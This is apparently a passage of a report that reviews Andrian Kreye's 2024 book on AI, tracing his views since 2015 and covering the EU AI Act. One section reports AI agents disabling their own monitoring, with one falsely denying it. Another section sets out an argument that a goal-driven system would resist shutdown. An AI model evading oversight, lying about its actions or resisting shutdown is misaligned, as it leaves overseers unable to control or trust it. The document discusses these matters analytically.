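Kreye is as impatient with hype as he is with panic. He calls the term "artificial intelligence" the digital world's first cloud of "fairy dust." He argues that it makes rigid procedures of sorting and calculating look like a mind, and that it distracted people from the fact that they were submitting to those procedures.

One of the book's three epigraphs comes from the American linguist Emily Bender, who proposed in 2023 that the discussion would become much clearer if people replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automation". When a bank announces that an AI has refused a loan, it sounds as if somebody clever examined the application. A customer who hears that the bank has automated its refusals will more naturally ask who set up the system, how often it is wrong and where to complain. Bender recommends questions of this kind, and they work equally well for a chatbot that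 gives medical advice.

Kreye doesn't follow Bender's advice strictly. Directly above her epigraph he prints one from David Bowie, who called the internet an alien life form. In chapter 1 he writes of a "new life form" in the silicon hearts of the machines. He also says that automation gave machines their first independence, but that machines making their own decisions was something new. If he is right, "automation" is too weak a word for AI. He wants to take the magic out of the technology and also convey how astonishing it is. That is understandable in a reporter, but it leaves the reader with two different pictures of AI.

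"Automation" is also the title of chapter 11, which covers the quarrel between enthusiasts and prophets of doom. According to its summary, the debate took on religious features that it never lost. Kreye dates the split into camps to twenty years before the boom, which is plausible. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that new technologies threatened to make humans an endangered species, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would merge with their machines and overcome death. These two visions easily recall the Last Judgement and eternal life.

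A belief's resemblance to religion is a reason to examine it more carefully, but it can't show that the belief is false. Researchers who take extinction seriously would reply that their argument doesn't depend on AI being monstrous or having a mind. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues point out that companies are racing to build systems that plan and act by themselves, and nobody knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the intended goals. Suppose a system has the task of keeping a service running. It would fail at the task if someone switched it off, so avoiding shutdown would be useful to it even if it felt no hatred or wish to live. A more capable system would be harder to stop.

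Calling the system "automation" doesn't affect this argument. Kreye's objection that some pioneers talk as if AI were a weapon of mass destruction instead of a technology doesn't affect it either, because nuclear weapons are both. A better objection is that a useful way to resist may be far from successful, and that people will notice and correct many failures before a system is capable enough to do lasting harm.

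Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects more than the technology's abilities will. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Kreye seems to want something similar, but their version has the advantage that people can build resilience without first deciding whether to be afraid.

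### What it means for AI to act on its own

Kreye writes in the foreword that AI can now act independently. In 2024, this was more true in laboratories than in daily life. Two years later, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are widely used, and some have done things nobody asked them to do.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In October OpenAI described two further cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the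 system supervising them, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

People had built these agents and given them work to do, so "on its own" can only mean that no person approved each step. In that sense Kreye was right, and earlier than many. Neither case comes close to a catastrophe or shows that an agent wanted anything. But both support the fear of losing control, which Kreye lists as justified. They also weaken his assurance that practice with older technology is enough preparation, because a company with more practice than almost anyone could not fully explain what its own agents had done.

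### Europe and digital humanism

In his last chapter, on the struggle over who controls AI, Kreye also discusses AI that recognises feelings. In his summary, he carefully writes only that Europe declares itself the centre of a digital humanism, without claiming that it is.

Digital humanism has at least two sources in the German-speaking world. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher in Munich, and Nathalie Weidenfeld argued in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018) that computers only simulate thinking and feeling, and that people must keep deciding how they live. The *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which began with a group around the computer scientist Hannes Werthner, is more political. It calls for laws based on broad public debate, for action against technology monopolies, and for humans to keep making the decisions that affect human rights. Many Germans appear to agree with that last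 demand. acatech reports that they accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker.

A person can support the political programme without sharing the philosophy. Even if a machine one day had feelings, there would still be good reasons for a judge to be someone citizens can hold to account.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts part of this programme into law. It sorts uses of AI by risk. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses, including systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2025 companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had to document them, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The strictest rules for permitted uses, such as software that selects job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026.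 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses of that kind and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

In autumn 2024, half of German internet users wanted stronger regulation of generative AI, but only 36 percent knew of the AI Act, according to bidt. The law doesn't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the autonomous weapons on Kreye's list of justified fears.

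## Reception, and Kreye's other statements on AI

### A business-book prize

This report's evidence for the book's reception is a prize nomination, not reviews. The book site Goodreads lists Kreye's title with the words "Nominiert für den Deutschen Wirtschaftsbuchpreis 2024" ("nominated for the German Business Book Prize 2024"), which could refer to either the longlist or the shortlist.

The business daily *Handelsblatt*, the Frankfurt Book Fair, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the company RoboMarkets award the 10,000-euro Deutscher Wirtschaftsbuchpreis to the best business book of the previous twelve months. They seem to define "business" broadly, since the shortlist included Sabine Adler's book about Russia under Putin, according to Aufbau Verlage's *Sabine Adler auf der Shortlist für den Deutschen Wirtschaftsbuchpreis* (2024).

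The nomination shows some interest in the book outside the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Kreye's employer, which has published much of his writing on AI. It is weak evidence that he explains AI well, because a business jury has more reason to care about his chapters on Amazon, Facebook and Musk than about how a neural network learns.

By 2024 Kreye had been writing about AI for almost ten years, and his earlier statements show which of the book's positions were new.

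### John Henry in the office

Edge used to ask its contributors one question a year, and in 2015 it asked what they thought about machines that think. That January, Kreye's arts section printed nine of the answers, including those of the computer scientist Peter Norvig and the musician Brian Eno (Edge, *Was denken Sie über Maschinen, die denken?*, 2015). Kreye's own answer, *A John Henry Moment* (2015), draws on the American legend of a steel driver who raced a steam-powered hammer, beat it and died.

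Kreye thought office workers now faced the same race. Employers have always replaced workers with more efficient methods or cheaper labour, he argued, and no labour is cheaper than a machine's. He expected most digital tools to outperform people at highly specialised tasks, but thought outstanding talent would stay in demand and no computer would ever replace a scientist, an artist or an innovator. Mid-level office workers would fall behind, and instead of being remembered in song like John Henry, they would "merely fade into a sad statistic".

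Machine labour isn't always cheap, as DEC found when it needed 59 people to maintain its expert systems. The bigger problem is that Kreye assumed machines would start with routine tasks, move on to harder ones, and stop short of the most skilled work. But language models became strong early on in programming and mathematics. Both take people years to learn, but software can check the answers. An administrator who spends the day sorting out exceptions and calming angry customers may be harder to replace than a good programmer. In the 2024 foreword, Kreye writes more broadly of machines taking over intellectual work.

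Much else in the 2015 essay reappears in the book. Kreye already described the public debate as "high masses of a new mythology", with one dogma about a machine that awakens as a superior spirit and another about machines that destroy mankind. He thought both distracted people from the real questions of jobs and power. In his summary of chapter 11, the debate likewise takes on religious features. He was also already impatient with the term "artificial intelligence", calling AI "mainly a synonym" for new levels of digital productivity, eight years before Emily Bender suggested the word "automation".

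Kreye's interest in institutions predates the book. In 2015 he said that machines could already do surveillance, warfare and torture better than people, because machines feel nothing and never tire. He exaggerated what machines could do at the time, but his main point was that organisations would decide what to use them for. The book's chapters on surveillance and Facebook are about such organisations.

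### From "nil" to "nobody knows"

Kreye's views changed most in how sure he was about the machines themselves. In 2015 he saw no chance of a "synthetic spirit" and no danger that machines would develop an evil consciousness and turn against mankind. He dismissed the singularity, the moment when AI escapes human control and surpasses human intelligence, as "technological rapture". The Rapture, in some Christian traditions, is the moment when God takes believers up to heaven.

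Kreye's main argument for these zeros was that evolution needed billions of years of trial and error to produce human intelligence, and AI doesn't have that much time. This is a poor argument because evolution has to wait for each generation to live and breed, while a program can play a game to the end, adjust its parameters and start again within seconds. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, a little over a year after the essay, having played far more games against itself than any person could play in a lifetime. Language models save even more time because they learn from text, which is already a product of human intelligence, and don't have to repeat the evolution that led to it.

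The second zero also answers the wrong question, because a machine could resist being switched off without any evil consciousness.

In 2015 Kreye insisted that AI mimics human nature and always would, but four years later he was less definite. In *The Overdue Debate*, which introduced a newspaper series on AI, Kreye (2019) described machines that learn and make decisions on their own. He also wrote that even if machines never develop consciousness and free will, the technology's possibilities exceed "even the imagination of scientists".

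By 2024 Kreye agreed with Stephen Hawking that nobody knows whether AI will harm humanity, and he considered the fear of losing control of it justified. Nine years earlier, he had treated the idea as a Silicon Valley religion. He deserves credit for changing his mind as the technology changed.

Kreye was still reassuring in 2024, but his reason had changed from what machines were unable to do, as he saw it in 2015, to what people had learned from decades of digital life. The older reason, if true, would have justified certainty about evil machines. Experience can't justify that, since experienced people also have accidents. The foreword contradicts itself about what is certain, perhaps because Kreye gave up the older reason but kept the confidence that went with it.

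In a 2015 essay, Kreye also gave technology a smaller role in history than he does in the book. He wrote that it can start and advance a historical shift but "will never be the shift itself". In the book, all four "big bangs" of the human mind are technologies. The two views are compatible if, for example, fire started the change and the growth of the brain was the change itself. But the book gives the impression that inventions drive history, while the essay gives that role to employers and governments.

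### Out of the bottle

In October 2017 Kreye went to London for a twelve-hour "marathon" of talks on AI that the Serpentine Gallery organised with Edge. The novelist Adam Thirlwell and the literary scholar Marina Warner proposed the djinn, or genie, of the *Thousand and One Nights* as a symbol for the new digital powers. The djinn is made of smokeless fire and grants wishes, and whoever lets it out has no idea what it can do. In *We Are in the Presence of a Formidable Creature*, Kreye (2017) judged the approach "just right".

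The genie image probably helps explain the title of the 2024 book. *Geist* is also the German word for a genie, and the German for "the genie is out of the bottle" is *der Geist ist aus der Flasche*. Kreye's title is nearly the same phrase with a machine in place of the bottle, though the wordplay is lost in the English translation, "The Spirit from the Machine". The title is still strange, because Kreye had put the chances of a synthetic spirit at nil.

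The genie also suits Kreye's advice about fear. In one of the best-known tales, a fisherman frees a genie that means to kill him, stays calm, and tricks it into climbing back into its jar. He is right to be alarmed, and panicking would have killed him. But the trick only works because the genie can go back in, whereas nobody can recall an AI model once its developer has published the parameters and thousands of people have copied them.

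Kreye's earlier book about how to deal with AI was titled *Macht euch die Maschinen untertan* ("subdue the machines"), which echoes God's instruction in Genesis to fill the earth and subdue it. TED dates the book to October 2018, while Edge gives 2019. In November 2018, he gave a talk with the same title (Kreye, 2018) at the Münchner Kammerspiele, a theatre in Munich. The earlier title is a command to take charge, while the 2024 title describes something coming out of the machine by itself. This contrast fits the move from machines as tools in 2015 to AI that can "act independently" in 2024, though titles are weak evidence for what an author thinks.

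The London report also helps explain why Kreye's later book calls AI a new life form while trying to strip it of its magic. The "formidable creature" in the report's headline comes from Murray Shanahan, a robotics researcher who had advised the makers of the film *Ex Machina*. Shanahan showed a diagram that placed human consciousness alongside that of animals, plants, rocks and planets, and argued that AI would need its own place on it. His example was the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which Kreye describes as a move of strategic beauty that no human player had managed before. Shanahan concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI to humans.

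If Kreye kept this view, he could consistently deny that AI is a mind like ours and still find it astonishing. It would also explain why Lee encounters AI as a being in chapter 21. But the terms "creature" and "life form" are misleading, because living things normally want to stay alive and AlphaGo had no such desire. Someone trying not to imagine a human being will probably imagine an animal, which is no more accurate.

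### A less comforting history

In London, Kreye also heard an argument that is awkward for his book. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who was then president of the Royal Society, recalled that the first industrial revolution had brought a hundred years of enormous poverty as well as progress. He said humanity had no idea what automating mental work would lead to.

Economic historians disagree about how badly living standards suffered during the Industrial Revolution. A hundred years of hardship is among their more pessimistic estimates, though British wages did lag behind output for decades. Kreye's parallel between digital and earlier history includes an industrial revolution, so anyone who finds the parallel reassuring also has reason to worry. The weavers who lost their living to power looms gained plenty of experience with machinery, but that experience did not restore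 their wages.

Two other speakers disagreed about whether frightening people does any good. Andrew Blake, who directed the Alan Turing Institute, called AI an exciting intellectual adventure and didn't want horror scenarios to slow it down. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, replied that the nuclear industry had declined because it played down its risks. In 2017 Kreye reported both positions without taking a side. His 2024 foreword combines Blake's dislike of horror scenarios with a list of dangers that Tallinn would mostly recognise. But by Tallinn's reasoning, people who are told that nobody need be afraid may stop trusting the speaker after the first serious accident, even about precautions.

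### The company he kept

The 2019 series in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* was part of an effort by the newspaper and Edge to introduce Germany to what Edge called "the more advanced ideas in AI". Most of the essays came from a book edited by John Brockman, the literary agent who founded Edge. In his opening article, Kreye argued that the sciences and the humanities had to discuss AI together, and promised replies from German and European thinkers. In June 2019 he won the Theodor Wolff Prize, a German journalism award, in the category "Topic of the Year".

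Several ideas from the series reappear in the book. The newspaper introduced an essay by the computer scientist Judea Pearl by remarking that scientists were developing AI they no longer understood themselves, and Kreye makes a similar point in chapter 1. Danny Hillis, whose parallel computer also appears in that chapter, wrote that states and corporations often behave like independent intelligent beings whose actions don't always serve people's interests. His idea is better than Kreye's comparison between Silicon Valley and the East India Company, because a company can pursue a goal that none of its employees would choose, whether or not it is richer than the state.

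The series began with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the newspaper introduced with the advice not to fear almighty machines. Kreye gave his own readers much the same advice five years later.

His article also shows how he met such people. Brockman had invited him to an evening of five-minute talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a dinner afterwards. Kreye compares it to a great reunion, "hugs and gossip included", and calls Brockman a "social alchemist". He was describing the network from inside, as an editor about to print essays from Brockman's new book. The guests disagreed about a good deal. The physicist Max Tegmark compared AI to a missile that people have to control precisely, while the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram was enthusiastic about its almost unlimited possibilities. But Brockman had chosen them. Of the eleven essayists whom Edge lists after Brockman's own introduction,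 two are women, Alison Gopnik and Anca Dragan. When Kreye writes in 2024 that the masculine form matches the reality of the field, he is partly describing the people Brockman invited.

Kreye's view of Germany's place in AI also seems to have changed. In 2019 he presented the country as needing an introduction to ideas from abroad, but in chapter 9 of the book he presents it as the inventor of the new AI. The two views are compatible, since Germany could have forgotten its own inventions. The later view gives German readers more reason to be annoyed with their governments and companies, and less reason to see AI as something Americans impose on them.

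### Since the book

At the 2025 conference of DLD, a Munich forum on technology and society, Kreye spoke with Fred Jordan, the head of FinalSpark, about organoid computing, which uses living nerve cells as processors. DLD's profile *Andrian Kreye* lists the session as "Can Nature Save AI?". FinalSpark is based in Vevey, on Lake Geneva, so it is very probably the laboratory Kreye mentions in his foreword. One attraction of organoid computing is that it might use little energy, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

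A processor made of human nerve cells is a test of Kreye's old argument that AI lacks evolution's billions of years, because its cells are products of that evolution. But evolution shaped the cells to work in a brain that has a body and a childhood, and a clump of them in a dish has neither. It would still have to learn whatever task people gave it, as SNARC did.

In 2026 the filmmaker and writer Alexander Kluge died at the age of 94. DLD's tribute to him quotes an essay in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in which Kreye called AI Kluge's "last adventure". Kluge was 38 when Alvin Toffler published *Future Shock* and past 90 when ChatGPT appeared, so by Toffler's account he should have felt overwhelmed, but he was evidently curious instead. One artist's example can't show that Toffler's diagnosis is wrong for everyone else, and an artist in his nineties didn't have to worry that AI would take his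 job.
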